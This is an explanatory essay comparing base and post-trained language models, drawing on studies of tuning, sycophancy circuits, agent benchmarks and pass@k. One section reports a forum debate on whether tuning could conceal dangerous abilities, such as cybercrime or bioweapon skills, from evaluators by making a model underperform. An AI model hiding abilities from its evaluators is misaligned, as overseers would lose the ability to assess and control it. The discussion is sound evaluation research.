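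The author acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. Measurements of variety mostly count words and phrasings, and a model that expresses its ideas in fewer ways may still have just as many ideas. Research also involves holding a long argument together and checking each step, and RLVR improves both. RLVR may also make unusual answers rare without removing them. Finally, developers often train a model on the worked solutions of earlier reasoning models before its own reinforcement learning starts, so there is no clean earlier version to return to.

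The author knows of no evaluation that has tested the idea. The essay suggests starting with open models that come in base, chat and reasoning versions and testing them on forecasting questions that have since been resolved. For philosophy, trained philosophers could grade each model's best attempt out of many on whether it identifies a false premise, weighs alternatives and keeps track of uncertainty. Even a positive result would not prove the claim about base models, since the best checkpoint might be one with plenty of chat training. For conceptual research, the essay suggests using one model to generate ideas and another to criticize them.

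### How far the testimony goes

Very few people could check what janus reported. Gwern later looked into who had access to GPT-4 base and found only janus and perhaps two others, plus people who used it through them. When janus posted the impressions, OpenAI had not yet given permission to share the outputs, so readers had to rely on janus's descriptions.

Janus also selected the outputs, choosing one of four continuations at every step and often cutting it off where the quality began to drop. More than half of the rejected branches were good enough to bookmark, which suggests that selection doesn't fully explain the quality of the outputs. But the same person wrote the prompts, made the selections and judged the results, and knew which model was writing.

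Nobody has published a blind comparison of GPT-4 base with the chat version. A fair one would give both models to equally skilled users, allow the same number of samples and the same amount of selection, and have readers rate the results without knowing which model wrote them.

People who hold this view reply that the usual tests aren't fair either. Jose argues that most evaluations give tuned models specified tasks in specified settings, where abilities like truesight rarely show up, and that researchers should spend more time on open-ended exploration. Inspecting Intelligence adds that RLVR improves what benchmarks measure, and that benchmarks leave out philosophical quality because there is little to grade it against. The reply has some merit, because a test of short questions with definite answers rewards the behaviour that post-training teaches, and a base model can lose marks just by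 failing to stop after its answer.

But the reply applies only to tests that tuning has shaped. Developers have no obvious reason to train their models to identify anonymous reviewers, and defenders of base models themselves offered author inference as an ability that ordinary tests would miss. Chat models turned out to be very good at it, and the base models in Laubrock's controlled comparison were better only at a related task, by a modest margin and from a low level. The evidence for the weak claim is stronger on variety, another ability that exam scores leave out. For the strong claim to hold, a base model would also have to outperform chat models on reasoning and knowledge when given a prompt that suits it.

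## The view that tuning exposes abilities the base model already has

If tuning neither damages a base model nor teaches it anything important, the base model and the chat model have the same abilities, and the chat model only shows them more readily. Many researchers hold something close to this. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave the idea its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that tuning teaches it which of the many kinds of text it can write to use with people. ("Alignment" here just means training a model to be a good assistant.)

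### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to make a chat model. Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000. They took 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, aiming for varied prompts and a uniform style of response. They used these examples to run SFT on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, with no reinforcement learning.

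Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with the leading chat models of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. But LIMA came fairly close to GPT-4 with very little tuning data.

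On a smaller LLaMA, training on 16 times as many examples of the same kind barely changed ChatGPT's ratings of the model's responses, while filtering the examples for better responses raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was also unreliable in longer conversations, but adding 30 example dialogues to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned most of this in pretraining.

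### Where the two models choose different tokens

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at what tuning changes. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt plus everything the chat model had written so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

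For Llama 2 7B, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Factual words mostly matched. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

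*Sparse but Critical* (2026) made a similar comparison for RLVR, using responses to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The probabilities were almost unchanged from the base model's at more than 83% of positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another.

These percentages are less decisive than they sound. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are so easy to predict that any two competent models will agree on them. The base model was also given the chat model's opening words, where the two differ most. Even at 77.7% agreement, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 45 positions in a 200-token response. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and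 how, could still be very hard.

### Chatting without any training

Lin and colleagues' second piece of evidence is harder to explain away. They got base models to chat using only a prompt, called URIAL, which contains a description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with answers in a typical chatbot style. The same prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, goes before every question.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5. The base Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version. Mistral 7B with URIAL also beat its official chat version, 4.63 to 4.44, but Llama 2 7B with URIAL scored slightly below its chat version. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the base Mistral with URIAL correctly mentioned Meta, while the tuned Mistral incorrectly answered that the name had not changed.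 Lin and colleagues still thought that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might require tuning.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the test on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Most base models with URIAL did worse than their chat versions, including GPT-4 base, which janus had praised so highly. It averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the March 2023 GPT-4, though GPT-4 was grading its own responses, which may have helped it. MT-Bench tests single responses to ordinary requests, so it is weak evidence about the best passages a skilled user could select.

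Most of GPT-4 base's deficit came from the second turn, where it scored 5.04 against 9.03. On the first turn the gap was one point. URIAL's samples contain no follow-up questions, and when Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. But the chat version scored 7.73, and adding more samples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

Part of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. With a temperature of zero and a penalty on repetition, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples in the prompt, and 7.00 with URIAL. So the base model needed less instruction than Lin and colleagues had thought, at least for a first reply. The chat version did well at almost any setting.

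### Training that ought not to work

Hewitt and colleagues asked how poor the training could be before a model failed to follow instructions. They altered Llama 2 7B in several ways and had a judge model compare its responses with those of the same model after ordinary SFT on LIMA's examples. A win rate of 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

| Change to the base model | Win rate against the SFT version |
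|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on LIMA's responses, without the instructions | 43.3% |
| Training on school mathematics only | 23.7% |
| Training on poems only | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs only | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes only | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1% |
| No training, three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, but its results table gives that figure for mathematics.)

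The model trained on responses alone never saw which instruction each response belonged to, yet it had a win rate of 43.3%, so tuning does not have to teach this connection. A further test showed that the base model could already match responses to instructions before any tuning. Given an instruction, it assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after SFT. However, it assigned a higher probability to other kinds of text than to either response. Zhao and colleagues found the same thing with prompts. Showing Mistral 7B three sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as showing both, with scores of 6.94 and 6.99.

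Poems are bad responses to most requests, yet a model tuned on them still wrote recipes and biographies when asked. So tuning doesn't need to show a model what a good general response looks like either. The exception was the model tuned on chess games, which answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games begin in so few ways.

The last row involves no training at all. The software multiplies each of the base model's token probabilities by a factor and rescales the results:

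new probability of a token ∝ base probability × exp(score from the rules)

This has the same form as the formula for the penalised reward, except that it applies to one token at a time and people wrote the scores by hand. One rule makes the response steadily more likely to end as it gets longer. Another penalises tokens that have already appeared, and the third raises or lowers the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. Removing any one rule cuts the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. This partly answers the chess worry, because the change that makes a base model follow instructions can be simple enough to write down in a few lines.

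Llama 2's pretraining data might have contained instructions with responses, which would make all this less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the training experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't intentionally included any, and got similar results. The bigger limitation is that they compared their models with a small model tuned on about a thousand examples. The three responses the paper prints from the rule-based model are all coherent, but only one is really good. The experiments show that a base model needs very little to start attempting what the user asks, but not that it then does the task as well as a fully tuned model would.

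### The same parts, turned up or down

Some researchers have looked inside the network for the effects of tuning. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies science questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt endorses a wrong answer. The researchers ran the model with and without the endorsement. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the endorsement into the run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery. They found that some heads in the earlier layers carry the stated opinion, while others in later layers retrieve whichever answer the model ends up giving.

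The opinion heads and retrieval heads both already exist in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads are the same before and after tuning. The retrieval heads have almost exactly the same effect in both versions. But the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Tuning seems to have made the model more responsive to what someone tells it without changing its retrieval of facts.

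The doubling is probably an overestimate, because picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model favours those that happened to grow. Across all the early heads, effects rise only about 1.33 times as steeply in the tuned model as in the base model. Also, only the tuned model had its chat template.

Pandere and Ranka (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested three small models on prompts containing a statement that contradicts a fact from pretraining. The tuned versions rejected a brief false statement far more often than the base versions did. Yet both versions relied on largely the same attention heads, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82, and tuning had changed how much each head contributed. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for heads that represent the task a prompt sets. Base models have these heads in mostly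 the same places as tuned models, but have fewer of them for most tasks.

It's less clear how tuning strengthens the effect of these parts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that when the relevant heads in a tuned model were given back their base-model weights, the model followed misleading hints about as often as before. However, copying the early layers of an SFT model into the base model made it follow the hints more often. This suggests that tuning mainly changes the information that reaches the heads.

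Tuning does change some of the base model's internal representations. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared directions in the networks' internal activations, meaning patterns that researchers can add or remove to change behaviour. The direction for truthfulness was nearly the same before and after tuning, and facts stayed in the same locations, but the direction for refusing a request was different. This isn't very surprising, because developers deliberately teach refusal. These studies mostly concern recall, agreement and refusal in small models, so they leave open whether tuning builds new parts for harder skills, such as writing a long proof.

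### Style without skill

Much of the evidence from LIMA, URIAL and Hewitt's experiments consists of ratings of chat responses, and such ratings can be badly misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open base models of up to 13 billion parameters on many ChatGPT responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and the raters often missed their errors.

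This weakens LIMA's main evidence, which consists of such comparisons, but it fits LIMA's conclusion rather well, since tuning changed the style and not the knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Imitation worked only when they limited it to a narrow task. Training on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 questions like those in one factual test brought a model close to ChatGPT on that test.

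Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the other copy solved 46.5%. A judge model using LIMA's judging prompt nevertheless preferred the LIMA copy's responses to these problems 84.4% of the time.

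They also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks. Accuracy kept rising, roughly as a power law:

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, because tuning a model for mathematics improves its reasoning as well as its style.

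The results refute the idea that a few examples are enough for everything, but they don't settle where the reasoning came from. One would expect a steady rise with more data if the model were learning mathematics, but also if it could already do the mathematics and needed many examples before it did so reliably.

### How much information tuning has to supply

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the dispute measurable. They look for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task with access to the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. If a very short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model.

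Without help, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is enough space for a few compressed examples but hardly enough to teach arithmetic. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of a small photograph, raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

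On this account, the power law in the number of examples is compatible with the success of LIMA, because a little information brings a base model close to its best score, while the last few points can take much more. Post-training reduces the information needed for those last points. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but for the post-trained version, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference.

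The method has two weaknesses. Nobody can prove that a program is the shortest possible, so when researchers find only a long program, they may have missed a shorter one. The method also measures only the length of the finished program, so a short program may still have taken a lot of effort to find.

The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, also appears to have lacked something that the tuned version had. The highest GSM8K score the researchers could get from the base version was 58.4%, even with programs of several gigabytes, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. Post-training included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

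### Equal ability, unequal access

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) still defends the strongest form of the hypothesis. It argues that post-training cannot elicit a capability that the model did not acquire in pretraining, so pretraining limits what the tuned model can do. Its evidence is that SFT on just 1,000 examples brought a model up to the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview. The claim is close to true by definition when it is only about eliciting, but it is doubtful as a claim about training in general. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT on good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced by itself.

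The more moderate version, that most tuning mainly exposes existing abilities, has much better support. It implies that the base model is as smart as the chat model. An expert with a good prompt could get about as much from the base model as anyone gets from the chat model, but no more, unless tuning had suppressed something useful. Everyone else would be better off with the chat model. Some researchers extend this view to reasoning models. Their methods include power sampling, which favours answers that have a high overall probability under the base model, and altering a base model's activations to trigger particular reasoning steps.

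Whether tuning exposes abilities the base model already has then depends largely on how much help the model may have before the help counts as teaching. Half a kilobyte raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72% on GSM8K. A user could probably type that into a prompt, but would first have to know what to type.

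## The view that tuning adds abilities the base model lacks

Some kinds of work leave few records in written text, so a base model may learn them poorly or not at all. A prompt can't make up for this, because it can only bring out an ability the network already has. People who hold this view can accept that training on a thousand examples can produce a decent chat assistant. They think answering a question in a helpful tone is the easy part, and that post-training matters most for long and exacting tasks.

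### Work that leaves few traces in text

The web mostly contains finished work. A published program doesn't come with the versions that crashed, and a textbook proof leaves out the author's wrong turns. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) write that pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions, which are records of a model working step by step with tools such as a command line. Code repositories don't make up for this, because they lack the testing, tool use and recovery from failure that went into writing the code.

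Recovery matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes an agent 100 steps, with a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, and the agent fails if it leaves any mistake unrepaired. If it never repairs a mistake, it finishes 13% of such tasks. If it repairs 30% of its mistakes, it finishes 24%, and if it repairs 60%, it finishes 45%. Errors also accumulate in requests with many conditions. A model that meets each of ten independent conditions 90% of the time meets all ten only 35% of the time, but if it meets each one 99% of the time, it meets all ten 90% of the time.

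Pretraining gives a network little practice at correcting its own mistakes, because it almost always continues text it did not produce. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole attempts, encounters its own mistakes, and is rewarded only if the final result passes. Behaviors that correct a failing attempt therefore become more common.

Training on outcomes can create new abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with a random network and learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the results of games against itself, without any human games. Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games and determine the result of each one. How far this happens in language models is an empirical question.

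### The gap between base models and the best tuned ones

The broadest evidence comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Zhang, Jin and colleagues asked what score a model can reach after post-training, given the amount of computing used to pretrain its base. They used scores for about 5,000 models, mostly from a public leaderboard of open models, and tested about 2,400 more themselves.

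For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the tuned models:

limit = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. The constant β can't be negative, so the limit never falls as compute rises. The curve is meant to lie above about 98% of tuned models at any given level of compute, so the fit penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98/0.02 = 49).

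They had good reason not to use the single best score. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Such a result may reflect training on the test rather than ability. The best score also tends to rise because more people have tried.

| Test | What it contains | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ operations | Gain from post-training |
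|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | 82.8% | Large |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9% | Large |
| BBH | Varied puzzles, many needing several steps | 70.0% | Much smaller |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% | Much smaller |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 53.5% | Much smaller |
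| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Much smaller |

Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a split between knowledge on one side and reasoning and instruction following on the other, but scores on BBH and MuSR, which also test reasoning, improve little with tuning. MATH and IFEval also require the model to write a response, while the other four tests are mostly multiple choice. A base model that rambles or uses the wrong format loses more marks when it has to write, so part of the gap may be unrelated to reasoning.

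Changes over time better support the view that tuning adds abilities. On four of the tests, a limit fitted to one period's models predicted the next period's well, but on MATH, newer models kept exceeding it at the same pretraining compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest on MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. So pretraining compute alone doesn't determine how good a model can become at mathematics. But the pretraining data also changed over these years, and many newer base models had seen far more mathematics, so the gains can't all be credited to tuning.

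The comparison is also uneven. The leaderboard data include 633 models built on Llama 3 8B, and the limit reflects nearly the best performance in such a large group, while each official base model was given the standard test without hundreds of people looking for a better prompt. The formula also counts only pretraining compute, so a model with a great deal of post-training sits at the same point on the curve as one with almost none.

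Another result favours the view that tuning exposes existing abilities. Base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than those with less, but the upper limit of tuned models' scores rose much more steadily with compute. This suggests that a base model's score is a poor measure of what it learned in pretraining. However, the gap between base and tuned scores would be the same whether post-training taught the missing ability or only made it easier to use.

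### Agents before and after post-training

In an early comparison of agents, METR (2024), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave several versions of GPT-4 the same simple program for running commands. The 195 tasks included repairing a server, building a small website and estimating unknown quantities. GPT-4 base succeeded on 5%, even with a demonstration in its prompt, and the June 2023 chat version succeeded on 30%. The chat version scored only 38% after METR improved the tools and prompts and added a reward model for choosing actions, and that difference could be due to chance.

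METR spent just a day or two on prompting the base model and thought more effort would probably have narrowed the gap. It also included some kinds of task only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one example, which may have inflated the differences between models.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, tried much harder to suit the test to base models. They presented each task as a log for the model to continue, with notes on what to do next alternating with commands and their results. A tuned model had written the first three steps, which explored the code without giving away the solution. If the base model repeated itself or tried to submit before changing anything, the software gave it one hint.

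The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software. On a sample of 100 tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4% when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it was in the format the researchers chose. Without the three opening steps, it solved 24%.

With this help, Qin and colleagues compared two base models with their official post-trained versions on the full set:

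| | Qwen3.5, base | Qwen3.5, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task in a single try | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Ended without changing the code | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Post-training roughly doubled how often the models tried a new edit after a failed test, as one would expect if outcome training gives them practice in recovering from failure. But the Qwen base model already ran tests in 86% of its attempts. The MiMo base model often kept exploring and never started to edit, although 63% of the changes it made in the 100-task sample were correct. Qin and colleagues conclude that several parts of the process are already present before post-training, and that the tuned models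 carry them out more reliably.

They call the comparison descriptive because the post-trained models ran in the ordinary agent program, without the special log. The three opening steps probably favoured the base models, but the unusual setup may have held them back in other ways. No fully matched comparison of a base model and its post-trained version on agent tasks seems to exist, and it's hard to see how to make one, because a setup that suits one model handicaps the other.

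### Agent practice inside pretraining

Adding agent practice to pretraining gives a cleaner test of whether it matters. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through five stages of pretraining. The second stage added questions, answers and instructions. By the end of that stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid, but the model solved only 10% of the SWE-bench tasks. The third stage introduced transcripts of agents at work, and the share of tasks solved rose to 27%.

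This is some evidence against the idea that a base model only needs to learn the right format, because the model had nearly mastered the format before the jump. But the third stage also raised the maximum length of the training text from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Agent logs are long, so some of the improvement may come from better handling of long text.

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of agent transcripts from that of other data. They mid-trained one copy of a Nemotron base model on 100 billion tokens of software data, and another copy on the same amount of data with a small share of agent transcripts. They then put both copies and the original through identical SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, the original solved 59.7% of tasks, the copy without transcripts 60.5%, and the copy with them 63.5%. With three tries per task, the figures were 69.8%, 72.6% and 73.2%. So the transcripts mostly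 made the model more reliable, while the ordinary software data did more to widen the range of tasks it could solve.

The gains are small partly because the SFT that followed also contained plenty of agent practice. The experiment also doesn't cleanly separate pretraining from tuning, because the transcripts were in a chat template and the loss covered only the assistant's turns, as in SFT. Singhal and colleagues want to move some of this learning out of SFT because very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. A base model trained this way may be a capable agent, but part of that ability comes from the kind of training that is usually done later.

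### Whether tuning could hide such abilities

Tuning can also conceal an ability, so some people concerned with AI safety want developers to test base models, as well as tuned ones, for dangerous capabilities. One user of an AI safety forum compared RLHF to training a chess program to put up a good fight but never beat its trainer. The program's rating would be low, but it would need to keep most of its chess knowledge to lose convincingly to players of different strengths. The user worried that testing only tuned models could miss abilities in the same way.

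Another user replied that this gets the incentives backwards for software and agent work. Developers sell their models for these uses, so their training resembles reinforcement learning to make the chess program win. The user agreed that the worry applies to tasks such as cybercrime or making biological weapons, where a tuned model may refuse or not try hard. But for those tasks they proposed testing a version trained to be as helpful as possible, with no safety restrictions, rather than a base model, which would probably do badly on long tasks even with careful prompting.

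The first user said they had only meant the chess example to show that training can hide an ability, and agreed that a purely helpful version would outscore the base model, perhaps by a lot. By the end, the two users disagreed little about agents. A third participant thought a base model's abilities should be easiest to see in the format of its training data, such as standard game notation for chess. The large effect of log format in the experiments by Qin and colleagues is consistent with that. But neither their results nor METR's give any sign that ordinary post-training hides agent skills.

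### More computing for reinforcement learning

Post-training used to take a very small share of the computing, so it was natural to assume that nearly all of a model's intelligence came from pretraining. That argument is weaker for Cursor's Composer 1.5, which had unusually heavy post-training. But Cursor's figure covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the computing went to reinforcement learning.

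The amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of how much a model learns. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, so a million attempts yield at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That seems better suited to selecting among existing abilities than to acquiring a large body of new facts. But AlphaZero learned from only wins, draws and losses, so a sparse reward doesn't rule out new skills.

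### Can a lightly tuned base model catch up?

Defenders of base models can object that the chat version has only had more practice at the task, and that the base model might catch up with a little training on it. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough test of this objection. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train base and chat versions of three models to work out why someone was asking a question and to answer accordingly. A judge model scored each answer on points that mattered to the person asking.

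The paper reports that the chat versions learned faster but finished only about 2% ahead on average. In its main results, however, the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral Small scored higher after training than the chat versions, at 0.457 to 0.450 for Qwen and 0.607 to 0.595 for Mistral. Only Gemma 3's chat version finished ahead, at 0.579 to 0.575.

However, when the models simply answered the questions before this training, Qwen's and Mistral's base versions already scored higher than their chat versions, and Gemma's was only slightly behind. The study therefore shows that chat training isn't a necessary preparation for this kind of reinforcement learning, but it provides little evidence about whether a base model that starts far behind its chat version can catch up.

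One reply to the objection is that fine-tuning is itself tuning. All six models had gone through 200 rounds of reinforcement learning in batches of 512, so none was still a base model. If a model can do a task only after such training, the training has contributed something, even if pretraining made the task easy to learn.

The amount of training needed is still informative, and agent tasks are a harder test than personalised answers. Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same SFT on 70,000 examples. Gemma 4 26B rose from 7.1% to 18.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%. Qwen's official post-trained version scored 49.4% in the same agent program, so the special setup for base models can't explain the remaining 12-point gap. The recipe wasn't designed to maximise the score, and a better one might close more of the gap. The untuned Qwen model also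 solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, so it's unclear whether the official training taught it new solutions or made it find the old ones more often. But 70,000 examples are 70 times as many as LIMA needed to become a passable chat assistant, and they weren't enough to make this Qwen model as good an agent as its official version.

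## What it means for one model to be more capable than another

In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, the official post-trained Qwen model solved more of the software tasks in one try than the untuned model did, but fewer than the untuned model solved within eight tries. Someone who needs a task done on the first attempt would say that post-training made the model more capable. Someone who cares which tasks a model can solve at all would first ask how many the official model solves within eight tries. These two people could accept the same figures and still disagree because they mean different things by "capable", and part of the dispute about base models comes from this difference in meaning.

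### Four measures

Researchers use at least four measures of capability, and each tends to favour one of the views.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | View it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Single-try performance on a plain request | Ask once in ordinary words and score the answer | Tuning adds abilities |
| Performance under the best prompt | Look for the prompt and settings that suit each model, then score single tries | Base models are smarter |
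| Success within k tries (pass@k) | Sample k answers and count the problem as solved if any is correct | Tuning exposes existing abilities |
| Performance after a fixed amount of fine-tuning | Give every model the same training on the task, then score single tries | Tuning exposes existing abilities |

Most people use AI by making plain requests, which post-training prepares a model for. Even so, chat models don't always handle plain requests better than base models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt contained no worked examples. The tuned versions caught up only when the prompt included examples.

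The strong claim that base models are smarter is about what a skilled user can get from them with the best prompt. There is a good philosophical case for measuring capability this way. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They separate competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose that ability in bad light. A careless prompt may likewise worsen a base model's performance without reducing its competence.

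But a prompt can also supply some or all of the answer. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. Prompts in real experiments are subtler, but the same worry applies to any prompt that contains hints, a plan or the first steps of a solution. Researchers also can't be sure they have found the best prompt.

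### Success within k tries

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

Researchers don't know p, so they generate n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The usual estimate for one problem is:

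1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. If fewer than k answers are wrong, the fraction is zero and the estimate is 1.

With 10 answers, of which 2 are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting p = 2/10 into the first formula would give 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. OpenAI's researchers used the better estimator in their work on Codex. *AGPO* (2026) points out that this estimator is also much less noisy than drawing just k answers per problem and checking whether any is correct.

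Two models can rank differently at different values of k. For example, a tuned model might have a 0.9 chance per try of solving each of 60% of the problems in a test, and no chance of solving the rest. Its base model might have only a 0.3 chance on each of those same problems, but a 0.02 chance on each of a further 20%. The tuned model's pass@1 would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the base model's would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.18.

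| Tries (k) | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 18.4% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 65.3% |
| 64 | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 60.0% | 79.9% |

The curves cross at the ninth try. By then the tuned model has solved nearly every problem it ever will, while the base model is still solving harder ones. Researchers have reported similar crossings in real models but disagree about how general the pattern is.

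*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) subtracts the base model's pass@256 from the tuned model's and treats a negative result as a sign that training has shrunk the set of problems the model can solve. In the example, the result is about −0.20. The paper adds that this number is useful only together with pass@1, and here the tuned model's pass@1 is nearly three times the base model's. The tuned model is therefore the better choice for a student who wants help with one problem, but a laboratory that can run 256 attempts and recognise a correct one should choose the base model.

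Success within many tries also matters to developers because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model produces. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as a measure of what a model could learn from such training. With 64 samples on each of the harder problems, the base model in the example has a 73% chance of producing at least one correct answer that training can reinforce, while the tuned model would never produce one.

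### Lucky answers

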